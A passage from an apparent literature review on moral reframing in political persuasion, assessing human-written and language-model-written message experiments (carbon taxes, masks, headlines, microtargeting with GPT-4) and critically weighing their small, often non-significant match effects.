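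In the military experiment, liberals also rated how convincing the article was. The fairness version scored 0.93 points higher than the loyalty version on a five-point scale, while the difference in support for military spending was 0.52 points. The ratings alone might have led a researcher to expect a larger change in attitudes than occurred.

### The case for reframing by 2019

In their 2019 review, Feinberg and Willer reported similar results from other researchers. In a representative sample of registered voters in California, arguments for giving undocumented immigrants legal status persuaded conservatives only when the arguments appealed to family unity. In another set of experiments, reframed appeals led both liberals and conservatives to give more to charities associated with the other group.

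Feinberg and Willer did not pool the effects of these studies, so their review gives no overall estimate of how much reframing helps. They also cited three studies with inconsistent results, and suggested that some of the messages may have linked the policy to the value too weakly or buried the moral argument among others. That may be right, but any failure can be explained this way afterwards. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers measured beforehand how well each message expressed its value, as Feinberg and Willer did in pilot tests for their 2015 experiments.

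In their review, Feinberg and Willer also recommend that speakers facing a mixed audience use the version aimed at opponents, because people who already support a policy seldom respond to the frame. If they are right, a campaign for a carbon tax doesn't need to sort readers by ideology. It can send everyone the patriotic version, which should win over some conservatives without losing any liberals.

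### Turning voters against their own candidate

Voelkel and Feinberg (2017), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, used reframing to reduce support for a candidate. In August 2016, 397 people read an attack on Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president. The loyalty version said that he had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War, and the fairness version said that he discriminated against Muslims. Conservatives rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 after the loyalty attack and 75 after the fairness attack. The confidence interval for this 19-point difference is wide, from about 6 to 32 points, because only 85 of the participants were conservatives.

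Five days later, another 392 people read an attack on the Democratic candidate, Hillary Clinton. The fairness version, which was matched to her liberal supporters, criticised her for taking millions of dollars from Wall Street banks for speeches. The loyalty version said she had failed the American ambassador and soldiers in Benghazi. Liberals put their likelihood of voting for her at 63 after the fairness attack and 76 after the loyalty attack. They also felt colder towards her after the fairness attack, but were equally willing to accept her as president after either.

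Voelkel and Feinberg also predicted an interaction between frame and ideology. In the Trump study, it was statistically significant for all three outcomes. In the Clinton study, it was marginal for warmth (p = 0.09) and not significant for acceptance (p = 0.16) or voting (p = 0.28). The second study therefore can't rule out that the Wall Street attack was stronger for everybody. Conservatives' ratings do little to settle this, because they put their likelihood of voting for Clinton at about 10 whichever attack they read. Moderates' ratings could fall further, and the frame made only a 2-point difference to them. This fits the theory, but the margin of error was more than 10 points either way.

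Both studies measured only the match effect and had no control group, so the gap could partly reflect supporters becoming more supportive after the mismatched attack. The two versions also made different accusations, so conservatives may have objected to draft dodging itself rather than responded to the loyalty frame. Participants stated their ideology only at the end, so the attack might have affected their answers.

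Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) provide firmer evidence about candidates in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*. Their two experiments had 4,138 participants in total, and one used a nationally representative sample. Conservatives supported a presidential candidate more when his progressive economic programme was presented through values such as patriotism, and liberals did not support him less, as would be expected from Feinberg and Willer's advice about mixed audiences.

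### Choosing among conservative values

A message meant for conservatives could appeal to more than one value. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 533 Americans. Those with stronger beliefs against masks tended to care more about group loyalty and to identify more strongly with America. The most common reason conservatives gave for not wearing a mask was that it was their choice. So loyalty and personal liberty both looked like promising frames.

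The researchers then showed 597 conservatives one of five videos. The loyalty video presented masks as a way to protect the community and the country, and the liberty video as a way to avoid lockdowns. A third video gave scientific information, a fourth combined all three approaches, and a fifth, the control, left masks out. Immediately afterwards, people who had watched the loyalty or combined video held weaker beliefs against masks than the control group did. A week later, only the loyalty video still made a detectable difference.

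The liberty video had no detectable effect, even though it appealed to a value that many conservatives had raised themselves. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that viewers found the argument implausible, because someone who doubts that masks work has little reason to believe masks would prevent lockdowns. To persuade, then, a message has to connect the value to the policy in a believable way.

The main tests compared each video with the control, so they measured each video's persuasive effect. The science video is the closest to a generic message, but the planned tests did not compare the loyalty video with it directly. No liberals took part, so the study cannot rule out that the loyalty video would have worked just as well on them.

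The evidence on behaviour is weak. The planned analysis found no significant differences from the control group in how often people said they wore masks. An unplanned analysis, which adjusted for how much people liked their video, found that viewers of the loyalty video reported wearing masks more often around family and friends. But how much people liked their video may have depended on which one they saw, so adjusting for it may bias the comparison.

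### Matching in conversations on the doorstep

All of these experiments took place in surveys. The strongest test outside a survey is *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022), a preregistered experiment with 1,034 voters and 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which supports abortion rights. The canvassers listened for the values each voter expressed, rather than guessing them from party or ideology, and then made their case in those terms. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they also changed voters' views on policy.

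The persuasive effect that Kalla and colleagues found is the effect of the whole conversation. Being listened to by a friendly visitor may have moved people as much as hearing an argument that fitted their values. Kalla and colleagues point out that an earlier study of long canvassing conversations found no effect on abortion attitudes, which suggests that the tailoring helped. But voters were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so differences in the canvassers, the voters or the timing could also explain the contrast. A stronger test would have the same canvassers hold both tailored and untailored conversations.

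### Do conservatives need a conservative argument?

Feinberg and Willer expected conservatives to respond to arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals to arguments based on care and fairness. But conservatives also value care and fairness, so they might respond to both kinds of argument. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) argue that the earlier experiments could not settle whether they do, because their designers had not considered the possibility.

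The earlier experiments partly support this criticism. The health care experiment had no control group, so both articles might have persuaded conservatives, with the purity article doing so more. The marriage experiment had one, but the confidence interval for the fairness article's effect on conservatives runs from about −0.54 to +0.40, so a benefit almost as large as the loyalty article's can't be ruled out. The environmental experiment fits the criticism less well, because conservatives scored no higher after reading the care message than after reading about neckties.

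Jansson and Strimling asked people for their views on nine moral issues, including pornography, military spending and same-sex marriage, on a scale from −100 to 100. About a week later, they asked the same people again. Before answering this time, some read a short argument for each position based on care or fairness, others read one based on loyalty, authority or purity, and a control group read none. The analysis covered 375 people, and the table shows the average change in their agreement.

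| Readers | No argument | Care or fairness | Loyalty, authority or purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |

Compared with the control group, care and fairness arguments raised agreement by about 9 points among both liberals and conservatives. Arguments from loyalty, authority or purity raised it by 8 points among conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. The design also gives a match effect, which was about 11 points for liberals and −1 for conservatives, or 5 on average. A campaign relying on these results would send everyone the care and fairness version, the opposite of what Feinberg and Willer advise for a liberal cause.

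Neither recommendation is well established. Jansson and Strimling's design is strong in that it covers nine issues and measures the same people before and after. But each figure for liberals or conservatives in the table is based on only about 50 people, and the arguments were a few sentences long, compared with roughly 260 to 350 words in Feinberg and Willer's 2015 experiments. Some of Jansson and Strimling's arguments may also have been poor examples of conservative reasoning, such as the one for universal health care, which was about purifying America of infectious diseases spread by the uninsured. On three of the nine issues, the arguments from loyalty, authority or purity moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, which contradicts both theories.

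In both sets of experiments, though, people's own values mattered more than their political label. In Jansson and Strimling's data, people who cared more about a set of values responded more to arguments based on it, and ideology made no further difference once the researchers accounted for those values. In the official English experiment, the fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among people who gave fairness unusually high importance and had no significant effect on those who gave it little. The corresponding difference between liberals and conservatives was only marginally significant. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues found that most liberals and conservatives share the same top value, care, which may make ideology an especially rough guide to a person's values.

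### Supporters may not pass the message on

A frame aimed at opponents can also make supporters less willing to share a message, an effect that attitude surveys miss. Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*, asked people how willing they would be to share messages for causes associated with their own side. Dolan (2026), in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, describes five experiments with about 3,500 participants in total. Liberals were less willing to share a message for abortion rights when it was framed around the sanctity of the family and social order than when it was framed around autonomy and rights. The same thing happened with a message against separating immigrant families. Conservatives were about equally willing to share messages for their causes in liberal or conservative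 moral language.

These experiments compared matched and mismatched messages, but they measured willingness to share, not persuasion. In the final experiment, liberals who thought the conservative language would spread conservative values were less willing to share the message. This is a correlation, and most of the evidence concerns hypothetical posts, but the findings still weaken the advice to give everyone the version aimed at opponents. A patriotic case for a carbon tax might leave liberals just as supportive of the tax but less likely to share the message, so a campaign that relies on sharing might still want separate versions.

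### What this led researchers to expect from language models

Matched messages had been more persuasive than mismatched ones on several issues, mainly among people who tended to oppose the position and had room to change their minds. These results gave researchers good reason to test whether language models could produce the same benefit at scale.

The results gave less reason to expect a large effect. Feinberg and Willer's match effects were roughly 10% to 15% of the range of a five-point scale, but they came from small samples with a single text per frame. Jansson and Strimling averaged over nine issues and found persuasive effects of only 4% to 5% of their scale's range. Their results also suggested that matching the argument might matter more for persuading liberals than conservatives.

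None of these experiments directly measured how much more a matched message persuades than a generic one. The mismatched message was sometimes close to generic, because it made the argument that advocates would have made anyway. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, 74% argued from liberal values, so a message that beat the fairness article also beat the usual argument. A generic message from a language model may be more persuasive than that. Asked for a persuasive argument for a carbon tax, the model might combine fairness, national security and economic evidence, which would leave less for matching to add.

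## Studies in which readers rate AI-written messages or choose between them

Most of the evidence in favour of AI-written matched messages comes from studies that ask readers about the message instead of the policy. Readers score a message for persuasiveness, rank it against others, or decide whether they want to read more. A high score shows perceived persuasiveness, not a change in attitude. A conservative may think the patriotic case for a carbon tax is the best she has heard and still oppose the tax.

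### Software that reframes existing arguments

Before ChatGPT existed, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) automated moral framing in *The Moral Debater* by extending Project Debater, an IBM system that assembles arguments from sentences in 400 million news articles. They added a classifier that labels sentences by moral foundation, so the system could keep only those with the chosen values. For each side of ten controversial topics, they produced one argument based on care and fairness, one based on loyalty, authority and purity, and one with no moral filter. Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the three versions by effectiveness. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best.

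| Readers | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity | No moral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| Conservatives | 1.63 | 2.23 | 2.13 |

Conservatives gave the lowest rank to the arguments that supposedly matched their values. This resembles Jansson and Strimling's finding that care and fairness arguments work on conservatives too, but six readers are too few to support a general conclusion. The filter also let some care and fairness content into the loyalty, authority and purity arguments, where it made up about a third of the moral passages that two of the researchers marked in the finished texts. The same two researchers rated these texts slightly less argumentative than the care and fairness ones (3.8 against 4.2 out of 5), so conservatives may have been responding to quality.

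In *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*, El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and Meta's Llama-2 rewrite arguments from the website debate.org that had failed to change the minds of liberal or conservative voters. The models changed the style to make the arguments more effective but kept the content and stance. Three liberals and two conservatives scored 100 of the originals and their rewrites from 1 to 5. Conservatives gave the originals 2.20 on average, the ChatGPT versions 3.36 and the Llama-2 versions 3.69. Liberals gave the same three sets 2.49, 3.51 and 3.32.

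These are large gains, but the originals were often untidy forum posts. In one example, the original spells "you" as "u" and the rewrite is formal prose. Conservatives' ratings for clarity rose almost as much as their ratings for effectiveness, from 2.31 for the originals to 3.70 for the Llama-2 versions. Nobody rated a rewrite intended for the other side, so the study does not measure the effect of matching a message to the reader's ideology. Conservatives liked the Llama-2 versions best, but the prompt for those versions did not mention the reader's ideology. The researchers had instead adjusted the model's internal activity towards arguments that had won over conservative voters.

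### Five speeches on climate action

Matz and colleagues tested more directly whether matching a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Their seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total and used very short prompts with GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT. Most concerned personality and consumer goods, but three used speeches in favour of climate action. ChatGPT wrote one speech for each moral foundation.

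In the first of these three studies, 192 people imagined five politicians giving the speeches and divided 100 points among them by how persuasive each was. They then answered a moral foundations questionnaire and reported their ideology on a seven-point scale. People who cared more about fairness gave more points to the fairness speech. The standardised coefficient was 0.25, meaning that a concern for fairness one standard deviation higher went with a quarter of a standard deviation more points. The coefficients for authority (0.22) and loyalty (0.17) were also statistically significant.

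Neither purity (−0.04) nor care showed a detectable matching effect. The printed coefficient for care is −0.06, but its confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.21, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. Care may be a poor basis for matching because most liberals and conservatives rank it first.

More liberal participants gave more points to the care and fairness speeches combined, with a coefficient of 0.22. Ideology accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in how people divided their points, as estimated by squaring this coefficient.

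Reading five speeches together makes their differences obvious, so the two later studies made them less noticeable. In one, 196 people read the speeches one at a time. They rated whether each was compelling and had made them more interested in supporting climate action, and said how much they would donate to the politician's campaign. In the other, which was preregistered, 320 people each read only one speech, based on either fairness or loyalty.

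| Participants | Speeches each person read | Outcome | Coefficient for ideology (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | Five together | Points | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.37) |
| 196 | Five, one at a time | Rating | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.33) |
| 196 | Five, one at a time | Donation | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.38) |
| 320 | One | Rating | 0.23 (0.02 to 0.43) |
| 320 | One | Donation | 0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |

In the first three rows, the coefficient shows how much readers' preference for liberal over conservative speeches rose with their liberalism. In the last two rows, it is the interaction between the speech and the reader's ideology, so its size is not directly comparable with the others.

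The preference for matched speeches also appeared, narrowly, when people read a single speech, so side-by-side comparison does not fully explain it. The effect on donations did not hold up in the single-speech design. Even among the 196 people who read all five speeches, a one-standard-deviation increase in liberalism shifted only about $2 out of a possible $100 towards politicians with liberal speeches, and nobody actually had to pay. The 320 participants also leaned so liberal that the researchers had to abandon their plan to divide them into two ideological groups, which makes the result weak evidence about committed conservatives.

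None of these three studies included a generic speech. Matz and colleagues compared personalised messages with generic ones only in their last study, which had 297 participants and matched advertisements to personality. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. The difference was not significant for Nike trainers.

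The Rome result does not transfer easily to politics. An advertisement can offer nightlife to an extravert and museums to someone else, so the two customers expect to get different things. An advocate can defend a carbon tax by appealing to different values, but every reader is still being offered the same tax.

### What a preference can and cannot show

Asking people to compare messages, as Matz and colleagues did, has two advantages. First, it separates people's views of a message from their enthusiasm for its cause. Asked how much a message changed her opinion, a keen environmentalist may report how much she supports climate action. Dividing 100 points among the messages removes this general enthusiasm, because everyone has the same total to give. Second, comparisons can detect a preference with fewer participants. Each person judges several messages, so differences between people matter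 less, and a couple of hundred participants may be enough, while detecting a 2-point change in attitudes can take thousands.

They also argue that the weaker effects on willingness to pay or donate fit a general pattern in behavioural research, where self-reports change more readily than behaviour. On this view, larger samples or repeated exposure might reveal an effect on behaviour that a single short message could not. That is plausible, but a preregistered null result does not support it.

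However, the points cannot show that any speech persuaded anyone, because someone who finds all five unconvincing still has to give away 100 points. When comparing speeches, readers may also judge the value instead of the argument. The loyalty speech opens with a question about whether readers feel loyal to their community and country, and the fairness speech with one about whether they believe in a fair and just world, so choosing between them is close to answering a questionnaire about values. In the points study, people completed the actual questionnaire after giving out their points, so some may have answered it in a way that fitted their choices.

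Ratings and attitudes can also diverge within one experiment. In Feinberg and Willer's study of military spending, the frame affected liberals' ratings of the article more than their support for the policy. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of studies released up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues separate direct measures of persuasion from proxy indicators and describe the evidence on microtargeting as mixed. In one study they cite, readers judged personality-matched political advertisements more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes instead and found no clear benefit from tailoring.

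The choice of outcome may explain some of that disagreement. So may the quality of the tailoring, as Teeny and Matz argued in their exchange with Hackenburg and Margetts. Ratings may also be an unreliable guide to behaviour, since survey preferences have failed to predict engagement with advertisements. Ratings are still useful for screening, because readers are unlikely to give much thought to a message they dislike at first sight.

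### Testing against a generic message

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging* (Behl and Zarbock, 2025), a marketing-conference paper, includes the comparison with generic messages that was missing from the climate speeches. Its 271 German-speaking participants answered questions about four trade-offs, such as lower taxes against a stronger social safety net. GPT-4o turned each person's answers into a political profile and used it to write arguments of about 200 words on nuclear power, a motorway speed limit, bans on extremist parties and Germany's limit on government borrowing. Every argument opposed the participant's position, so nobody could rate it highly just because they already agreed with it.

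Participants read either arguments written for their own profile, arguments written for the opposite profile, or generic ones. The generic prompt also told GPT-4o to act as an expert in targeted political communication, so it did not put the generic messages at an obvious disadvantage.

| Outcome | Matched | Mismatched | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement after reading (1 to 9) | 3.05 | 2.95 | 3.22 |
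| Perceived quality of the argument | 4.68 | 4.66 | 4.69 |

Agreement was 0.10 points higher for matched messages than for mismatched ones. It was 0.17 points lower for matched messages than for generic ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Generic messages did significantly better than mismatched ones. Perceived quality was almost identical across the three groups, so in this study even the quality ratings showed no benefit from matching.

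The results varied by issue. On party bans, matched messages averaged 0.61 points higher than mismatched ones but only 0.08 higher than generic ones. A study without the generic group could have presented the 0.61-point gap as a success for targeting. On nuclear power and the speed limit, matched messages had the lowest averages of the three message types, although those differences could easily be due to chance.

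The study had only about 90 people per group and no control group. Before showing the messages, Behl and Zarbock recorded only whether people agreed or disagreed with each position. They also avoided emotional appeals for ethical reasons. Participants could not reliably tell targeted messages from generic ones, which may mean that GPT-4o made little use of the profiles. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from better matching.

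### Making liberal headlines acceptable to conservatives

A language model can also adapt human-written text. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news outlet. They chose the ten headlines that a separate group of conservatives trusted least from a pool of twenty. In two preregistered experiments, participants read all ten with their subheadings, each randomly shown in its original or altered form. They rated on seven-point scales whether each headline was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story and whether they would be open to considering its perspective.

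In the first experiment, with 176 Republicans, o3-mini could only replace emotive words with milder ones. For example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission" in the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". The changes had no detectable effect. Trust rose by 0.05 points (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17), and the other two ratings moved even less.

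Participants in the main experiment, who saw only one version of each headline, did not perceive a significant difference in bias between the original and altered versions. But when another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the altered ones as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 against 63.1. People comparing versions side by side can therefore notice a difference that has little effect on someone reading normally.

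In the second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, o3-mini could make deeper changes, including restructuring whole sentences. Its instructions were to lower the emotional intensity and use "a conservative communication style". The same headline became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". The table shows how reframing changed the ratings of real people and of readers simulated by o3-mini.

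| Rating | Conservatives | Simulated conservatives | Liberals | Simulated liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Tells the whole story | +0.19 | +0.48 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| Open to its perspective | +0.32 | +0.53 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Biased against own side | −0.38 | −0.96 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

Conservatives found the reframed headlines more trustworthy, more complete and less biased than the originals, and were more willing to consider the headlines' perspective. Liberals did not react against the reframed headlines and trusted them slightly more than the originals. This is encouraging for an outlet that wants to reach conservatives without annoying its usual audience.

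It is less clear that matching the headline to readers' ideology produced the gain. The reframed headline was the match for conservatives, and the original was the match for liberals. Reframing raised conservatives' trust by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but it also raised liberals' trust by 0.14. Averaged over both groups, matching raised trust by only about 0.1 points, so some of the improvement probably came from changes that appealed to both groups.

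One such change is greater caution. The original headline presents it as fact that the policy licenses discrimination, while the new one attributes that view to unnamed people. A weaker claim is easier to accept, whatever the reader's politics. When a separate group of conservatives compared the reframed headlines with the originals, they judged that factual claims had changed in 38.1% of comparisons, against 24.0% for the word swaps. The results held after Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how similar the two versions seemed, but this adjustment can't fully separate the effect of a conservative style from that of a more hedged claim. A third version, written in a calm and cautious style without any reference to conservatives, would have helped to separate them.

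Unlike the moral reframing in the previous section, this reframing also changed tone and attribution without appealing to values such as loyalty or purity. Feroz and Kunst describe their outcome as receptivity rather than persuasion. A conservative who becomes more open to an article has not necessarily changed her view of the policy, and reading it more closely might lead her to think of counter-arguments. The method would also make false headlines easier to trust, so Feroz and Kunst recommend checking the facts before reframing.

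### Why simulated readers are a poor substitute

If simulated readers responded as people do, a campaign could test thousands of frames without recruiting anyone. Feroz and Kunst tested whether they do by creating a simulated counterpart for each participant with usable data. They gave the model that person's age, gender, race, political side, familiarity with each topic and scores for traits such as trust in the media, then asked it to rate the same headlines.

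The word swaps did not move real conservatives' ratings, but the three main ratings from conservatives simulated by o3-mini improved by 0.25 to 0.29 points. Because o3-mini had also written the altered headlines, it might have been biased toward its own output, but five other OpenAI models also predicted significant benefits. For the deeper reframing, o3-mini predicted the overall direction correctly but overestimated the reduction in conservatives' perception of bias. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5 made the largest overestimates on three of the four outcomes. Three of the six models also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur.

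All six models also wrongly predicted that reframing would increase trust and openness more among people who identified strongly with their political side. Feroz and Kunst found no such pattern among the human participants. Instead, reframing had a larger effect on people who trusted the media less. It raised trust in the headline by 0.36 points among people one standard deviation below average in media trust, and by 0.17 points among those one standard deviation above. People who already trusted the media may have had less room to improve their opinion of the headlines. A campaign that relied on the simulations would therefore have overestimated the effect of reframing and targeted the wrong people.

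All six models came from OpenAI, so other companies' models might do better, but the errors concern basic features of how people read the news. In the first experiment, people's trust in a headline rose by 0.87 points for each standard deviation of familiarity with the topic. Among o3-mini's simulated readers, trust rose by only 0.03 points, even though the model had the same information about familiarity.

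### Getting climate sceptics to open the article

In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon measured upvotes and bookmarks by 1,999 Americans on a simulated social media site. These measures are closer to what people do online than a rating of trust. The researchers asked Llama 3, a Meta model with downloadable weights, to rewrite news headlines so that they stayed true to the article without contradicting someone who thinks climate change is not happening. The headlines were therefore matched to a belief about climate change, not directly to a political ideology.

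The researchers used human checks to narrow 58 articles to 28. They dropped 11 because the new headline did not make sceptics in a separate sample expect a more agreeable article. Another 19 failed a professional fact-checker's strict standards for accuracy and relevance.

Participants saw a feed of 20 headlines, including 11 about climate change, each shown in its original or altered form. They voted all 20 up or down, then bookmarked at least ten to read later. Among the 469 sceptics, who thought climate change was natural or not happening, altered headlines raised the chance of an upvote by about 10 percentage points, but the 6-point rise in bookmarks was not statistically significant. Among the 1,414 people who accepted that humans are the main cause, altered headlines raised upvotes by about 1 point and lowered bookmarks by about 4, and neither change was significant.

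The researchers preregistered the difference between believers and sceptics as their main test, and it was significant for both upvotes and bookmarks. If the original headlines are counted as matched for believers, matching raised each measure by about 5 percentage points on average. This comparison is better evidence of matching than the gain among sceptics alone, because a headline that was simply more appealing would have attracted both groups.

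Some of the rewrites, however, changed the subject as well as the framing. "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies", which drops the claim about climate change. A sceptic who upvotes the second headline may only be showing an interest in birds.

Altered headlines might still be a good way to get sceptics to read an article they would otherwise avoid, provided they do not then feel tricked. Every participant read one climate article they had bookmarked. On average, the altered headlines did not reduce trust in the article or make people regret choosing it. In two of four versions of the analysis, though, sceptics were relatively more likely than believers to regret a choice based on an altered headline. Bago and colleagues suggest that these headlines may have led sceptics to more alarming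 articles than they would otherwise have chosen.

After reading the article, participants saw their earlier answers about climate change and could revise them. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by an average of 0.8 to 2.7 points on scales from 0 to 100, and the shift was about the same whether the headline was original or altered. Some participants may have revised their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

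The altered headline did not make the article more persuasive, so any benefit would come from getting more sceptics to read the article. If the 6-point rise in bookmarks is real and each additional reader's belief shifts by the full 2.7 points, the average belief among all sceptics who saw the headline would move by less than 0.2 points out of 100.

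## Experiments that measure attitudes after one AI-written message

A single AI-written message can shift people's attitudes slightly, even when the model knows nothing about its readers. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues (2025) had some people read an AI-written case for a policy, such as a carbon tax, paid parental leave or an assault weapons ban, and others read an unrelated text. Support for the policy was typically 2 to 4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, among people who had read the case for it. A campaign can get this effect from one generic message, so separate versions for liberals and conservatives are only worth writing if they persuade more.

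### GPT-4 in the role of a partisan

The closest test of ideology-matched framing is the partisan role-play experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. In late 2023, they recruited 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They chose three statements: vaccine mandates are a good response to global pandemics, elections in the United States are rigged, and deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration.

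The researchers randomly divided participants into nine groups. The control group read nothing. Each of the other eight groups read one message about each of the three statements, arguing either for all three or against all three. Each group's messages came from one of four sources: political consultants, GPT-4 without a role, GPT-4 playing a Democrat or GPT-4 playing a Republican. Participants answered four questions about how much they supported each statement.

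In this crossed design, some members of each party read messages in Democratic language and others read messages in Republican language. A match effect therefore could not arise just because GPT-4 imitated one party better than the other.

Every published result is a difference in support for the statement. The matched version persuaded more if that difference is positive for messages arguing for the statement, or negative for messages arguing against it, since those aim to lower support. The match effect was 1.71 points for messages in favour (p = 0.112) and −0.58 points for messages against (p = 0.600). Both results slightly favour matching, but chance could easily have produced either.

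Readers of matched messages ended up more supportive of the statement than readers of generic messages, by 1.23 points when the messages argued for it (p = 0.258) and 1.28 points when they argued against it (p = 0.244). The second difference is published as a positive number, although it means the matched messages persuaded slightly less. The table below reverses the signs for messages against a statement, so that a positive number always means the matched message persuaded more.

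| Position argued | Matched minus mismatched | Matched minus generic |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.26 | +2.55 |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +1.21 | +1.48 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +3.69 | −0.33 |
| Average of all six | +1.1 | 0.0 |

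The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the p-values, are roughly −0.4 to 2.7 points for the average match effect and −1.5 to 1.5 points for the average gain over generic messages. The average match effect is far smaller than the effects of 10% to 15% of the scale's range that Feinberg and Willer found with human-written articles.

Two of the six match effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Matched messages beat mismatched ones by about 4 points when they argued that elections are rigged and when they argued against vaccine mandates. But the matched messages against mandates were no more persuasive than the generic ones, so that effect arose entirely because the mismatched messages were less persuasive.

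Matched messages arguing that elections are rigged also beat generic ones, by 2.55 points (p = 0.024), but the difference was not significant after the correction. The results for the opposite position cast further doubt on it. Matched messages arguing that elections are not rigged did 2.44 points worse than generic ones. So whichever side the message took, people who read a matched one ended up about 2.5 points more convinced that elections are rigged than people who read a generic one. If matching made arguments more persuasive, it should have strengthened that belief when the message argued for it and weakened it when the message argued against it. The pattern could be due to chance or to a quirk of the texts, since GPT-4 wrote only three for each combination of role, issue and stance.

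Both significant match effects concerned positions associated with the American right. Matched messages beat mismatched ones by about 3 points on average across the three right-leaning positions, but did slightly worse across the three left-leaning ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the role-play messages were highly effective at moving Democrats towards positions they would normally oppose. This fits the theory behind moral reframing, that opponents respond to arguments made in their own terms. Under that theory, Republicans should also respond to a Republican case for vaccine mandates, but the results for left-leaning positions show no sign of this.

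The experiment's design may also have limited the frames' effect. Readers identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time, so many of the matched messages may not have sounded much like the reader's own side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that real influence operations could add party cues and might persuade more people, but that extra persuasion would come from the cue rather than the frame. The experiment also used three highly polarised issues, on which some readers already agreed strongly with the message and could not agree much more.

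### Tailoring to personal details

Hackenburg and Margetts had run a larger experiment with GPT-4 earlier in 2023. Each of their 8,587 American participants first reported ten personal details. Seven were demographic, such as age, religion and occupation, and the other three were party, ideology and political engagement. Most participants then read a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. For 64% of participants, GPT-4 tailored the message to between one and nine of their own details. For 10% it used incorrect details, for 16% it wrote a generic message, and the remaining 10% were the control group.

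The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved readers compared with the control group. The average gives more weight to issues with more precise results.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
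| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly tailored messages moved readers 1.71 points more than wrongly tailored ones (p = 0.152) and 1.37 points less than generic ones (p = 0.226). Neither difference was statistically significant. Generic messages moved readers about 3 points more than wrongly tailored ones, a significant difference (p = 0.016).

On NATO, the correctly tailored message clearly beat the wrongly tailored one (5.62 against 0.96), but the generic message beat both. An experiment with only the two tailored groups would have made microtargeting look successful. On sanctions against China, the generic message beat the correctly tailored one by more than 4 points. On digital privacy, it made no difference whether the tailoring was correct. The renewable energy messages barely changed anyone's attitude, probably because support was already extremely high.

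Ideology was only one of the personal details used to tailor messages in these results. If the software chose each detail equally often, about half of the correctly tailored messages used the reader's ideology, and about seven in ten used ideology, party or both. A wrongly tailored message might have misstated the reader's occupation but been right about her politics, or not mentioned politics at all. The gap between correct and wrong tailoring is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of matching ideology.

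Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether some personal details were more useful than others for tailoring messages. They found no significant difference (p = 0.689), so nothing suggests that knowing a person's ideology helped more than knowing any other detail. Giving GPT-4 more details did not help either. Each extra detail added about 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and messages tailored to nine details did no better than messages tailored to one.

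### Were these the wrong details?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the climate-speech ratings described earlier, objected to any conclusion that AI cannot make personalised messages more persuasive. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected because GPT-4 had been given so little information about its readers. They described the ten details it received as "simple sociodemographics" and contrasted them with the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research.

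Hackenburg and Margetts called this claim puzzling. They replied that decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender do much to shape people's attitudes and how they receive political messages. Campaigns can also obtain these details, whereas they seldom have psychological profiles of voters. Hackenburg and Margetts still said they expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation.

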